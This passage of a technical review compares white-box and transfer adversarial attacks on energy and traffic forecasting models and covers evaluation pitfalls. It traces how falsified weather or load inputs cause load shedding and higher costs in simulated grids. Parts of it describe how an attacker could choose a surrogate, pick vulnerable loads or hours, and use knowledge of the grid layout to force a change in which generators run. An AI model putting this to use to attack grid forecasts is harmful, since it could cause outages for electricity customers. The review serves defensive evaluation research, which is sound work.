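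The linear approximation of Demontis and colleagues shows why the ratio should have the same target in its numerator and denominator. The size of the target's gradient then cancels, leaving cos θ, the alignment between the two models. If the targets differ, the ratio also includes the relative size of their gradients, which is unrelated to transfer.

A transfer ratio still depends on the error measure. If the errors of 2, 6 and 10 are RMSEs, the ratio is 0.50. The corresponding MSEs are 4, 36 and 100, which give a ratio of (36 − 4) / (100 − 4) = 0.33. Squaring increases the white-box error the most, so the same attack appears to transfer less well.

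The ratio is also unreliable when the white-box attack adds little error. The white-box attack on model C adds only 1 percentage point, so if retraining the surrogate changes the error under the transfer attack by 0.2 points, the ratio changes by 0.2. Researchers should therefore report both added errors alongside the ratio.

A ratio above 1 means that the white-box attack wasn't the strongest one available. This happened in some of Su and colleagues' transfers to a transformer model. An attacker who has the target model can also train a surrogate and use its perturbations, so the denominator should be the best result from any attack available to them, which keeps the ratio from exceeding 1.

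### Experimental choices that distort the comparison

Some experimental choices make the transfer attack look stronger than it would be in practice, and others exaggerate the white-box attack. Choices that exaggerate the white-box attack can make the transfer ratio too low, even though they overstate the danger of that attack.

| Choice | Result it affects most | Likely effect on the transfer ratio |
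|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on the target's own data | Transfer error too high | Too high |
| Same architecture for surrogate and target | Transfer error too high | Too high |
| Weak or badly tuned white-box attack | White-box error too low | Too high |
| No correction for random noise | Both attacks get credit for the effect of noise | Too high if below 1 |
| True future values in the attack's loss | Both errors too high | Either direction |
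| Physically impossible inputs | Both errors too high | Either direction |
| Different false values for the same reading | White-box error too high | Too low |

**Surrogates that resemble the target.** Baronov and colleagues advise giving the surrogate the same training data and architecture as the target. An experiment that does this measures the best case for a transfer attacker, and few real attackers could create these conditions.

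Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tested how well attacks transfer between different models in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. They collected separate sets of images from Bing and Google and trained 72 classifiers, using three architectures and four class balances (the share of training images in each class). The surrogate and the target can match or differ in data source, architecture and class balance, which gives eight cases. Attacks worked much better when the architectures matched and barely worked otherwise.

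A forecasting experiment could use the same design for data source and architecture. Class balance has no exact equivalent, but the range of weather in the training data may play a similar role. If a surrogate were trained only on mild winters, for example, its training data would contain little about how demand responds to severe cold.

Someone attacking a national load model in Europe could easily have much of its training data, although Alecci and colleagues call it unrealistic for attackers and victims to share a dataset. For a model trained on private household readings, researchers should train the surrogate on different households. Su and colleagues use the same training split for all four of their models, so their transfer results apply best to models trained on public data.

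Attacks can transfer differently even when their surrogates have the same design. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* compared two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights. Among the adversarial images that fooled at least one target, the two surrogates gave matching results for how well the image transferred in only 27% of cases for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones. Averages over thousands of forecasts should vary less than results for single images, but measuring how much they vary requires more than one surrogate per architecture.

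An experimenter who tries ten surrogates and reports only the one that worked best on the target has used information that a transfer attacker wouldn't have. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that the choice of surrogate alone could produce high success rates on image classifiers under the usual permissive test, an untargeted attack with a large budget. For stricter tests, it adds targeted attacks and a budget a quarter of the size. Forecasting researchers could test whether an attack still transfers when the budget is small and when the attack has to push the forecast towards a chosen curve.

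Selecting which forecasts to score has a similar effect, as in the selective attack of Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues.

**True future values.** When the loss includes the actual future load, a white-box attacker knows the sign of the target's error. A transfer attacker knows only the sign of the surrogate's error, but the two signs will often match, for example when both models underpredict load during the same cold snap. The future values therefore strengthen both attacks, and which one benefits more depends on how similar the models' errors are. Researchers can avoid this effect by computing perturbations without the future values and using those values only to score the result.

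A solar farm produces nothing at night, so a reading of 5 MW at 02:00 is impossible, and even a simple data check should reject it. An attack's ability to create such a reading depends on how its changes are limited. Su and colleagues cap each change at 10% of the reading, so a zero stays zero. Zhang and colleagues allow the same maximum change to every reading in a window, and their datasets include solar output. Unless the software also blocks changes at night, their attack can turn a night-time zero into a positive reading.

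Their allowance is also proportional to the variance of the window, which is measured in squared units, so taken literally it depends on whether the data are in kilowatts or megawatts. If a solar farm's output has a standard deviation of 10 MW, its variance is 100 MW², and an allowance of 0.5 times the variance permits changes of 50 MW, or five standard deviations. In kilowatts, the same rule permits changes of 5,000 standard deviations. Standardising the data first would remove the problem.

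Heinrich and colleagues derived their limit of about 0.5 metres per second from a turbine's power curve, which makes it easier to interpret. Physical limits should also apply at every step of the attack, because removing impossible changes afterwards, as Kortmann and Cramer did, may leave a weaker attack than one computed within the limits from the start.

**Missing baselines.** A transfer attack should be compared with random noise of the same size, which shows how much damage an attacker could do without any model. FGSM usually moves every input by the full ε, whereas noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε moves each input by half as much on average. Moving each input up or down by ε at random is therefore a fairer comparison.

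Keeping the most damaging of 100 noise patterns, as Heinrich and colleagues did, gives a stronger baseline. But choosing that pattern requires the target's forecasts and the true values, so the baseline no longer represents an attacker who knows nothing.

A second baseline changes every reading of one kind by the same amount, such as changing every temperature by 4 degrees. In the linear Swiss example, this baseline achieved 64% of the white-box shift. A transfer attack with a ratio of 0.6 would therefore have gained nothing from its surrogate, and comparing it with a noise baseline wouldn't reveal that.

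Simple changes to an input can work better than computed attacks. Alecci and colleagues compared six basic image edits, such as blurring or adding a black square, with seven computed attacks. The edits worked better in 24 to 30% of the comparisons, depending on the task, mostly when the surrogate and the target had different architectures.

Researchers should also compare a new method with established attacks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, BIM with momentum, introduced in 2018, had an average success rate of 38.3%, while three later gradient methods averaged between 31% and 36%. Wang and colleagues conclude that some earlier studies probably didn't make fair comparisons.

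### One reading, one false value

Temporal consistency means that a falsified reading has the same false value in every input that contains it. Many published attacks treat each window separately, so one hourly reading may take up to 96 different values if the window is 96 steps long.

Treating the windows separately gives the attacker far more freedom. A run of 1,000 successive windows of 96 readings contains only 1,095 different readings, but the attacker can choose 96,000 values.

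For example, suppose a linear model with a three-hour window forecasts the next hour's load as 0.8 times the latest reading, minus 0.3 times the one before, plus 0.4 times the one before that, plus a constant. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 100 MW, and who treats each window separately, can raise every forecast by 80 + 30 + 40 = 150 MW. But they have to raise each reading when it is new, lower it an hour later and raise it again an hour after that.

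Adding 100 MW to one reading changes the next three forecasts by +80, −30 and +40 MW. If the attacker adds 100 MW to every reading, every forecast rises by 90 MW. Over a long series, no other consistent attack, meaning one that uses the same false value for a reading in every forecast, can raise the average forecast by more. That is 60% of the 150 MW the attacker could add by choosing different false values for each forecast. The best consistent attack is therefore a constant shift, which many experiments leave out.

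The attack's effect fell much more for TimesNet, the convolutional model in Su and colleagues' test on road traffic data. White-box FGSM raised the model's squared error by 86%, but nobody could carry out that attack by falsifying a sensor. When each reading had to have a single value, the increase was 3.8%.

The second figure may be too low, however, because Su and colleagues made FGSM consistent by randomly picking one of the values computed for each reading. If half of those values are increases and half are decreases, the choice is little better than noise. The 15% increase from their pooled-gradient method is a better estimate of what a consistent white-box attacker could do to this model.

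The same test suggests that dropping the consistency rule helps the white-box attack much more than it helps transfer. When Su and colleagues dropped it, FGSM's average effect on the other three models changed only from a 0.7% fall in error to a 0.2% rise. The additional white-box damage came from details of the attacked model that the others didn't share. An experiment without the rule can therefore show a huge gap between white-box and transfer attacks, most of which would disappear in practice.

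Whether the rule applies depends on where the attacker intervenes. Kumar, Sadasiyan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, define two attackers who sit between a data stream and a model. One can change each item once, subject to a limit on the average change:

(1/t) Σᵢ d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) ≤ ε

Here t is the number of items and d measures the distance between the true item xᵢ and its false version xᵢ′. The other attacker can change an item again in every window that contains it. The limit then covers all w versions, where w is the window length:

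(1/wt) Σᵢ Σₖ d(xᵢ, xᵢᵏ) ≤ ε

The first attacker is a special case of the second in which all the versions are equal. A model that withstands the second attacker therefore also withstands the first, but a successful attack by the second doesn't show that the first could succeed.

The second attacker could exist in energy forecasting. If a utility sends the whole window to a cloud service for each forecast, someone who controls the connection could alter each request differently. The service could easily detect this by comparing successive hourly requests, which should share 95 of their 96 readings.

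### A reporting checklist

A study that compares white-box and transfer attacks on a forecasting model should report:

- the full surrogate-by-target matrix, with clean errors and several training runs of each model
- absolute errors at several budgets, alongside any percentages, scores or ratios
- transfer ratios for a fixed target, using the strongest white-box attack tested
- results for full-size random noise and for a constant shift at the same budget
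- which data, architecture and settings the surrogate shares with the target
- whether the attack used true future values, and how the attacker could have obtained any other inputs
- the budget in physical units, with the limits that rule out impossible values
- whether each reading has a single false value, and if not, where the attacker intervenes
- how the researchers chose the surrogates and time steps, with clean errors for the same steps

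## How much weaker are transfer attacks than white-box attacks?

In published experiments on energy data, transfer attacks add about 30% to 66% as much error as white-box attacks on the same models. The gap varies more between pairs of surrogate and target models than between studies. Attacks built on some surrogates have almost the full white-box effect on one target and almost none on another.

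### Nine attacks on four models

Su and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, using four forecasting models of different types. FreTS is a multilayer perceptron that works on the frequencies in a series, SegRNN is a recurrent network that reads the series in segments, TimesNet is convolutional, and iTransformer is a transformer. They trained each model on three public datasets: readings from electricity transformers (ETTh1), customers' electricity consumption, and road occupancy. They used the first 70% of each series for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for the attacks.

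Each model received 96 values and forecast the next 96. The attacker could change each value by up to 10%, and the iterative attacks took ten steps of 1% each. A falsified reading had to keep the same value in every window that contained it.

Su and colleagues compared their pooled-gradient method, MI-TGAM, with eight others. Four are the general-purpose attacks FGSM, BIM, PGD and BIM with momentum. The other four come from forecasting research. ATSG is FGSM with absolute instead of squared error. TCA is BIM with a limit based on how similar the altered window is to the original. ADJM is the method of Jiao and colleagues that predicts which direction would do more damage, and BO is the Bayesian search.

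The table gives the average percentage rise in MSE across all four models for white-box attacks and across all twelve pairs of different models for transfer attacks.

| Attack | Transformers, white-box | Transformers, transfer | Electricity, white-box | Electricity, transfer | Traffic, white-box | Traffic, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.1 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| BIM | 6.3 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
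| PGD | 4.6 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| BIM with momentum | 6.4 | 4.3 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| ATSG | 5.7 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| ADJM | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| TCA | 5.5 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| BO | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| MI-TGAM | 10.9 | 6.5 | 25.7 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 2.1 |

MI-TGAM did the most damage in both settings on all three datasets. Dividing its transfer figure by its white-box figure gives the transfer ratio, because both are percentages of the same models' clean errors:

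- transformers: 6.48 / 10.9 = 0.59
- electricity: 7.99 / 25.7 = 0.31
- road traffic: 2.09 / 9.5 = 0.22

The same calculation with MAE, which doesn't square the errors, gives higher ratios of 0.73, 0.41 and 0.33.

An attack with a lower ratio can still do more damage in transfer. On electricity, MI-TGAM has a ratio of only 0.31, compared with 0.55 for FGSM, yet it did nearly twice as much damage in transfer. Its ratio is lower because its white-box damage was more than three times FGSM's. An attacker choosing a method should therefore look at the transfer column and ignore the ratio.

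### Pairs of models on the electricity data

Results vary widely between pairs of models, which the averages don't show. This table gives the rise in each target's MSE under MI-TGAM on the electricity data, with the transfer ratio in brackets. For example, an attack computed on FreTS raised SegRNN's error by 12.9%, while a white-box attack on SegRNN raised it by 14.8%, so the ratio is 12.9 / 14.8 = 0.87.

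| Surrogate | Target FreTS | Target SegRNN | Target TimesNet | Target iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreTS | **15.5%** | 12.9% (0.87) | 5.4% (0.22) | 17.5% (0.31) |
| SegRNN | 13.2% (0.85) | **14.8%** | 6.9% (0.29) | 16.6% (0.30) |
| TimesNet | 5.4% (0.35) | 4.2% (0.28) | **24.2%** | 7.6% (0.14) |
| iTransformer | 7.8% (0.50) | 5.6% (0.38) | 0.1% (0.00) | **55.6%** |

FreTS and SegRNN were the best surrogates. Attacks computed on them raised the other models' errors by 10.92% and 11.36% on average, compared with 5.56% for attacks computed on TimesNet and 4.11% for those computed on iTransformer. Attacks transferred between FreTS and SegRNN, in either direction, lost only about 15% of the white-box effect.

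iTransformer looks like a puzzle at first. It was the easiest model to attack, both with its own gradients and with other models' perturbations, but it was the worst surrogate. Most of this comes from how sensitive it is as a target. In the straight-line approximation of Demontis and colleagues, the transfer ratio equals the alignment between two models' gradients, which is the same in both directions. The ratios in the table are roughly symmetrical in this way: 0.87 and 0.85 for FreTS and SegRNN, 0.29 and 0.28 for SegRNN and TimesNet, and 0.30 and 0.38 for SegRNN and iTransformer. The match is looser for FreTS and iTransformer, at 0.31 and 0.50, but the raw percentages for that pair differ by more than a factor of two.

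iTransformer also had the lowest clean error on the electricity data, so accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a surrogate. On the traffic data, iTransformer was again the most accurate model, with an MSE of 0.412, and raised the other models' errors by only 1.53%. SegRNN was the least accurate, at 0.694, and the best surrogate, at 4.21%. This matters for the black-box attack that Yang and colleagues outline for wind speed forecasts but don't test. Their attacker would train several models and use the most accurate one as the surrogate.

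For an operator choosing between these models, percentages can mislead. These are the MSEs on the electricity data:

| Model | Clean | Worst transfer attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreTS | 0.195 | 0.221 | 0.225 |
| SegRNN | 0.206 | 0.233 | 0.237 |
| TimesNet | 0.259 | 0.277 | 0.322 |
| iTransformer | 0.154 | 0.181 | 0.240 |

Even under the worst transfer attack, iTransformer had a lower error than any other model had on clean data. It loses its lead only if the attacker has its parameters, in which case FreTS and SegRNN do slightly better. So the choice of model depends on whether the operator can keep the parameters secret, at least for attacks of this strength.

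The ranking also changes with the data. On the transformer readings, iTransformer was the hardest of the four to attack with its own gradients.

### When a transfer attack beats the white-box attack

On the transformer readings, MI-TGAM raised iTransformer's error by 8.1% when its perturbations were computed on iTransformer, 9.9% when computed on FreTS, and 10.6% when computed on SegRNN. The SegRNN transfer attack therefore raised the error 1.31 times as much as the white-box attack (10.6 / 8.1).

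A white-box attacker could also train a SegRNN, so 10.6% can be used as the white-box figure for this target. This lowers the average ratio over the three surrogates from 1.02 to 0.78. The ten steps on iTransformer's own loss probably got stuck at a low local maximum.

Transfer attacks can also make a model's forecasts more accurate. On the traffic data, MI-TGAM lowered SegRNN's error by 2.7% when computed on TimesNet, 1.3% on iTransformer and 0.1% on FreTS. SegRNN's average transfer ratio is therefore negative, at −0.34.

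However, SegRNN's error on this dataset seems to fall under almost any disturbance. The Bayesian search lowered it by 3.8% whichever model it searched, so we can use that attack as a rough substitute for random noise, which the experiment doesn't include. Relative to that 3.8% drop, the white-box attack adds 4.0 + 3.8 = 7.8 points of error, and the three transfer attacks add 3.7, 1.1 and 2.5, an average of 2.4. The corrected ratio is 2.4 / 7.8 = 0.31, close to the electricity average. On this reading, the perturbations did transfer, but the benefit of the disturbance outweighed the damage. It is unclear why SegRNN benefits.

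### Did the other attacks get a fair test?

To give each reading a single false value, Su and colleagues picked at random from the values produced by overlapping windows. This weakened the rival attacks enough to change the ranking of the methods. With TimesNet as the white-box target on the traffic data, ADJM raised the error by 1.2% with random selection and by 105% without it, going from one of the weakest attacks to the strongest. This may be because ADJM pushes some forecasts up and others down, so values picked from different windows often work against each other. MI-TGAM's lead in white-box attacks is therefore partly due to how badly its rivals were adapted. Adding up or averaging the rivals' changes to each reading would have been a stronger test.

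MI-TGAM's advantage in transfer is better supported, because MI-TGAM also transferred best in the test without the single-value rule. But all the transfer effects in that test were tiny, and the test covered only one surrogate and one dataset.

PGD had a different handicap, because ten steps of 1% can't always reach the 10% limit from its random start. A value that starts at −6% and needs to go up gets only as far as +4%. If the gradient's sign never changes, the average change is 7.5%, or three-quarters of the limit. PGD's damage was close to that fraction of BIM's, at 72 to 74% on the transformer and electricity data, in both white-box and transfer attacks. More steps would probably have closed this gap.

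Su and colleagues also varied the settings, but only for white-box attacks on SegRNN with the transformer readings. Larger budgets increased the damage and widened MI-TGAM's lead, while longer input windows weakened every attack. A single MI-TGAM step was almost as effective as ten. Because they didn't vary the budget for transfer attacks, these results don't show whether the ratio rises or falls with it.

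### Ten per cent of what?

Su and colleagues define the budget as 10% of each value in the raw series, but they don't say whether they applied it before or after standardising the data (subtracting each series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation). The errors they report must come from standardised data. Road occupancy is a fraction between 0 and 1, so an MSE of 0.412, equivalent to a typical error of 0.64, would be too large to make sense on the original scale.

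The two interpretations of the budget can differ by a factor of ten. Suppose a customer's consumption averages 900 kW with a standard deviation of 200 kW, and one reading is 1,000 kW. A limit of 10% of the raw reading allows a change of 100 kW. The standardised reading is (1,000 − 900) / 200 = 0.5, so a limit of 10% of that allows a change of 0.05 standard deviations, or 10 kW. Under the standardised limit, a reading equal to the average couldn't change at all.

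The white-box and transfer attacks have the same budget, so their ratio is a fair comparison at that budget. But an operator can't tell from the 55.6% rise for iTransformer how many kilowatts of tampering would cause it.

### How much depends on knowing the future?

The attacks also use the true future values. Knowing these values helps an attack most when the damage is small compared with the models' ordinary errors, as it was here.

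For FreTS on the electricity data, the white-box attack raised the RMSE from √0.195 = 0.442 to √0.225 = 0.474, so the typical shift in its forecasts must have been at least 0.033. If an attacker who didn't know the future caused a shift of that size, it would move the forecast toward the true value about half the time. The MSE would then rise by only 0.033² = 0.0011, or 0.5%, instead of 15.5%. For iTransformer, the same calculation gives 6% instead of 55.6%. The 0.5% and 6% figures are minimums, because the white-box attacks may have caused larger shifts, partly in directions that didn't increase the error.

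The transfer ratio would probably change as well. When the direction of the shift is unrelated to the forecast error, the added MSE is the square of the shift, so a transfer attack that shifts the forecast half as far as the white-box attack adds only a quarter as much MSE.

Forecast errors with the same sign may also explain some of the good transfer results between FreTS and SegRNN. An experiment in which the attacker tries to raise every forecast would separate this effect from similarity in how the models respond to their inputs.

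### Household power in 2020

*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) is an early comparison of this kind. Mode and Hoque trained a CNN, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit network (GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM) on three years of hourly data from one household, then attacked the models on data from the fourth year. The models predicted the household's active power from the previous 14 hours of seven electrical measurements.

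The table gives the percentage rise in RMSE under BIM, which took 200 steps of 0.001 within a budget of 0.2.

| Surrogate | Target CNN | Target LSTM | Target GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | **25.9** | 18.7 | 18.1 |
| LSTM | 16.9 | **22.9** | 11.2 |
| GRU | 16.5 | 11.7 | **21.7** |
| Average transfer ratio | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

For the CNN, the ratio of transfer to white-box is ((16.9 + 16.5) / 2) / 25.9 = 0.64. FGSM was weaker in both settings, with an average rise of 14.4% in white-box attacks and 8.8% in transfer attacks, a ratio of 0.61. When Mode and Hoque repeated the experiment with Google's share price, BIM's ratio was 0.65.

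The CNN was both the easiest target and the best surrogate, unlike iTransformer on the electricity data. More surprisingly, the LSTM and GRU were poor surrogates for each other, even though both are recurrent networks with similar gates. Attacks from the CNN did at least 60% more damage to either one than attacks from the other recurrent network, so the CNN would have been the better surrogate even for an attacker who correctly guessed that the target was recurrent.

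The attacks would be hard to carry out as tested. Mode and Hoque's inputs include the household's voltage, current and active power, which are physically linked, so changing each one separately can produce contradictory readings that a simple check could catch. The method also computes changes for each window separately, so the same hour can have up to 14 different false values.

### Attacks on a detector

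Zhang and Sikdar report both white-box and transfer attacks on detectors that label a day of demand forecasts, divided into 48 half-hour slots, as normal or attacked. In their scenario, a customer inflates the forecast demand in some slots so that other customers move their consumption elsewhere, which lowers the price the attacker later pays. The attack succeeds if the detector labels the inflated forecasts as normal.

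In this study, five networks served as both surrogates and targets. Attacks computed on one network using BIM plus momentum succeeded on average 90% of the time against that network and 38% of the time against the other four. Attacks transferred well between the LSTM and GRU, at 67% and 79%, but Mode and Hoque found the opposite, so similar architectures don't reliably help or hinder transfer.

Zhang and Sikdar then tested their ensemble attack on three detectors outside the ensemble. With BIM as its update rule, the attack succeeded 96% of the time against the five networks in the ensemble and 72% against the other three. The 72% is an average of 42%, 83% and 91%, so it is a poor guide to any one detector. The experiment included no white-box attacks on these three, so their transfer ratios cannot be calculated.

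The advantage of using five surrogates is also smaller than it looks. With momentum, the ensemble attack and an attack using a single surrogate, a radial basis function network, both had an average success rate of about 73% against the same three detectors. The ensemble attack kept total demand closer to its original value, with an average difference of 12 kW compared with 56 kW for the single surrogate, but this may be due to a separate step that makes the changes add up to roughly zero. An attacker could add the same step to a single-surrogate attack.

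### Energy studies without a measured gap

Other recent energy studies discuss both kinds of attacker without measuring the difference. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* defines a white-box attack and a version that estimates gradients from queries, but doesn't report separate results for the two. Instead, it compares its sparse attack, which changes only ten weather values per step, with PGD. The sparse attack raised the MSE of an LSTM load model 2.4 times as much as PGD did on average, and that of a combined CNN and LSTM 3.4 times as much. The choice of white-box method can therefore affect forecast error as much as the attacker's level of access does in other studies.

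Kortmann and Cramer use only white-box attacks in their 2026 study of electricity prices. They mention that they found economic losses in earlier work even when the attacker had no explicit knowledge of the price model or the factory's scheduling model. Comparing the losses caused by the two kinds of attacker would be useful because, in their white-box results, a larger forecast error doesn't always cost the factory more.

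### The same training data

Converting Su and colleagues' results to RMSE makes them easier to compare with Mode and Hoque's. The conversion hardly changes the ratios because the increases are small.

| Data and attack | White-box rise in RMSE | Transfer rise in RMSE | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer readings, MI-TGAM | 5.3% | 3.2% | 0.60 |
| Electricity consumption, MI-TGAM | 12.1% | 3.9% | 0.32 |
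| One household, FGSM | 14.4% | 8.8% | 0.61 |
| One household, BIM | 23.5% | 15.5% | 0.66 |

The ratios for the household are high even though Mode and Hoque attacked each window separately. In Su and colleagues' test on traffic data, attacking windows separately increased white-box damage far more than transfer damage, which would lower the ratio. The three household models may respond to their inputs in more similar ways than the four newer ones. With so few models and datasets, the range from 0.32 to 0.66 can't be used to predict the ratio for another operator's model.

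All four ratios also come from surrogates trained on the target's own training data, as in the Swiss load experiment. Mode and Hoque trained all three networks on the same three years of records from one house, and few attackers would have such private data.

It is unknown how much the ratio would fall if the target and surrogates were trained on separate data. The surrogates of Demontis and colleagues still worked well with separate data, but they were image classifiers. Researchers could measure the effect on forecasts with existing data, for example by training the target on data from half of the electricity customers and the surrogates on data from the other half.

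## What happens to grid operations and costs when forecasts are manipulated?

A wrong forecast does harm only through the decisions based on it. Two attacks that add the same forecast error can have very different consequences, because one may not change the operator's plans while the other leaves a power station off when customers need it. A transfer ratio compares forecast errors, so it doesn't measure how much less harm a black-box attacker would do to a grid or a business than a white-box attacker.

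### Scheduling power stations from a forecast

Large power stations can take hours to start, so operators choose the day before which ones to run. They call this choice unit commitment. Chen and colleagues use a standard version in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*. For each generator g and hour t, the operator decides whether the generator is on (u = 1) or off (u = 0) and plans its output p. The aim is to minimise the cost of generation and start-ups, subject to limits that include:

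Σ_g p_g,t = L̂_t

u_g,t · p_min ≤ p_g,t ≤ u_g,t · p_max

|p_g,t+1 − p_g,t| ≤ R_g

The first line makes the planned output equal the forecast load L̂. The second keeps each running generator between its minimum and maximum output. The third, the ramp limit, caps how fast a generator can change its output. The operator also keeps spare capacity on running generators, called a reserve, in case the load exceeds the forecast.

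On the day itself, the operator divides the actual load L among the running generators as cheaply as possible. This step is called economic dispatch:

Σ_g p_g,t + LS_t = L_t

Load shedding (LS) means disconnecting customers because the running generators can't supply everyone. Only the first stage uses the day-ahead forecast, so an attack on that forecast causes harm by changing which generators are running.

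This invented example covers one hour on a system with two plants. Plant A supplies up to 600 MW at €20 per MWh and is always on. Plant B supplies between 100 and 400 MW at €50 per MWh, costs €10,000 to start, and runs only if the operator commits it the day before. The reserve is 3% of the forecast, and each MWh of shed load costs society €10,000.

| Actual load | Forecast | Plants running | Result | Cost |
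|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 MW | 700 MW | A and B | A supplies 600 MW, B supplies 100 MW | €27,000 |
| 700 MW | 560 MW | A | A supplies 600 MW, 100 MW shed | €1,012,000 |
| 560 MW | 560 MW | A | A supplies 560 MW | €11,200 |
| 560 MW | 700 MW | A and B | A supplies 460 MW, B supplies 100 MW | €24,200 |

The forecast that is 140 MW too high adds €13,000 to costs, because plant B starts unnecessarily and displaces cheaper power, while the one that is 140 MW too low adds €985,000. Over-forecasting can also cause technical problems, such as when the load falls below the combined minimum output of all the running plants, but it usually just raises costs.

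The cost also jumps at one point instead of rising steadily with the error. The operator commits plant B whenever the forecast plus reserve exceeds 600 MW, which happens for any forecast of at least 583 MW. If the actual load is 700 MW, an attack that lowers the forecast by 110 MW has no effect, but one that lowers it by 120 MW causes a shortage of 100 MW. If the first is a transfer attack and the second a white-box attack, the transfer attack causes no harm even though it shifts the forecast by 92% as much.

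### The Swiss load study

In their first study, Chen and colleagues traced the effects of an attack on weather data through to the power stations. They tested a surrogate attack and a query attack on the Swiss load models, both with the budget of 4 degrees Fahrenheit described earlier.

On clean data, the models had MAPEs between 1.5% and 1.7%. The researchers then used the attacked forecasts to schedule a simulated grid with seven generators and a 3% reserve for ten weeks.

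| Attack | MAPE under attack | Days with load shedding | Days with broken ramp limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 9.0–12.7% | 27% | 90% |
| Query | 11.7–13.1% | 31% | 86% |

A 9% error at a load of 8,000 MW is 720 MW, while the reserve is only about 240 MW. But the attacks caused load shedding on fewer than a third of the days, probably in part because generating capacity comes in large blocks. A running plant, like plant B in the example, often has far more spare capacity than the reserve rule requires.

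Broken ramp limits were much more common. They occur when the load changes faster than the running generators can follow. For instance, a false forecast can hide a steep evening rise in load, so the operator runs too few flexible plants to meet it.

The query attack produced larger forecast errors than the surrogate attack, as expected, since its attacker can observe the target's response. The operational results don't clearly show that either attacker is more dangerous to the grid. Over 70 days, the percentages correspond to 19 days of load shedding for the surrogate attack and 22 for the query attack, but the surrogate attack broke ramp limits on more days, 63 against 60.

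They are also close to a best case for the surrogate, which had the target's own training data and belonged to the same model family. The simulated grid also makes the consequences look worse, because it had only seven generators and leaving one off removed about a seventh of the capacity on average. A real system has many more units, so a moderate forecast error would usually change the running capacity less. But the simulation had no transmission lines, so it missed shortages that occur when power can't reach customers.

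### Adding transmission lines

In their follow-up study, Chen and colleagues added a power network, using two standard test grids with 14 and 118 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect). Each load had its own forecast, and the attacker could falsify the temperatures for only some of the loads.

The 14-bus grid had a capacity of 15,500 MW, over 1.5 times the yearly peak load, and shed no load with clean forecasts. The shortages under attack therefore happened because plants were off or lines were full, not because the grid had too few plants. With a budget of 5 degrees, the query attack caused forecast errors of more than 1,200 MW, which exceeds the 3% reserve of 285 MW even when the forecast is 9,500 MW.

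This study also compared a query attack with a white-box attack on the same forecasting model, a recurrent network with a MAPE of 1.58% on unaltered inputs. The two attacks produced similar errors, whether the attacker was raising or lowering the forecast. For a model with few enough inputs, query access may therefore be almost as useful to an attacker as knowing the parameters. Chen and colleagues ran the grid simulations only with the query attack, so the results don't show whether the white-box attack would have caused the same amount of load shedding.

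In the most damaging version, the attacker also knows the grid's layout. The attacker finds lines and generators close to their limits, picks a load near them, and computes one attack that raises this load's forecast and one that lowers it. The attacker then solves the unit commitment problem for both and keeps the attack that is more likely to change which generators run. This process repeats until the schedule changes or the attacker has attacked the maximum number of loads allowed.

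With this method and a 5-degree budget, the attacker caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Falsifying the forecast for a single load was enough on more than 40 days. Attacks on randomly chosen loads also caused load shedding, but the attacker had to falsify more forecasts for the same effect.

An attacker with only black-box access to the forecasting model can still know a great deal about the grid. In this experiment, knowing the grid clearly increased the harm, while knowing the model's parameters hardly changed the forecast error. Studies that report only white-box and black-box forecast errors don't measure the effect of knowing the grid.

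On the 118-bus grid, the researchers present results for a single day, on which they falsified the forecasts for five or ten loads. The false forecasts led the operator to switch off several generators, and the simulation then produced overloaded lines, generators at full output and load shedding. This shows that a local attack can have effects across a large network, but one day is not enough to show how often it would.

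All these simulations fix the list of running generators the day before. A real operator sees during the morning that the load is higher than forecast and can start fast plants, buy power from neighbours or correct the next forecast. Switzerland in particular has a lot of hydropower, which can start within minutes, and strong connections to the surrounding countries. The simulated days with load shedding are therefore better read as days when the day-ahead plan failed.

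### Costly hours and cheap hours

The cost of an attack varies by hour for the same reason it jumps in the two-plant example. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) simulated attacks with a budget of 3%, using demand, renewable and power plant data from the Texas grid operator. For each hour, the study subtracted the normal cost from the cost under attack and divided the difference by the average hourly cost.

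The results formed two clusters, with costs rising moderately in many hours and enormously in a few that the study calls extremely vulnerable. In some hours, the attack made electricity cheaper. This can happen when a lower forecast keeps an expensive plant off and the remaining plants still meet demand.

An average cost increase hides this pattern. An attacker who could identify the vulnerable hours in advance would need to falsify only a few forecasts, so an operator would want to know how many of these hours there are and when they occur.

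Unlike load forecasts, wind and solar forecasts are more dangerous when they are too high. Conventional plants have to supply the load minus the renewable output, so a wind forecast that is 500 MW too high leaves the same gap as a load forecast that is 500 MW too low. In *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied such attacks on a 30-bus test grid, where the attacker tampers with weather forecasts that the operator downloads from an outside service.

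The method includes the forecasting model in the attacker's optimisation problem and improves the false weather data step by step, so the attacker needs the model or a good copy of it. The researchers then assessed the effect on power system operation. Kortmann and Cramer, who review the study, say this involved optimal power flow, a calculation that finds the cheapest generator outputs that keep the network within its limits.

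Ruan and colleagues report severe economic losses and, in the worst cases, a collapse of the simulated system. As in the Swiss study, whether a small test grid collapses depends on how much reserve the simulation includes and how freely the operator can react.

### Restarting the grid after a blackout

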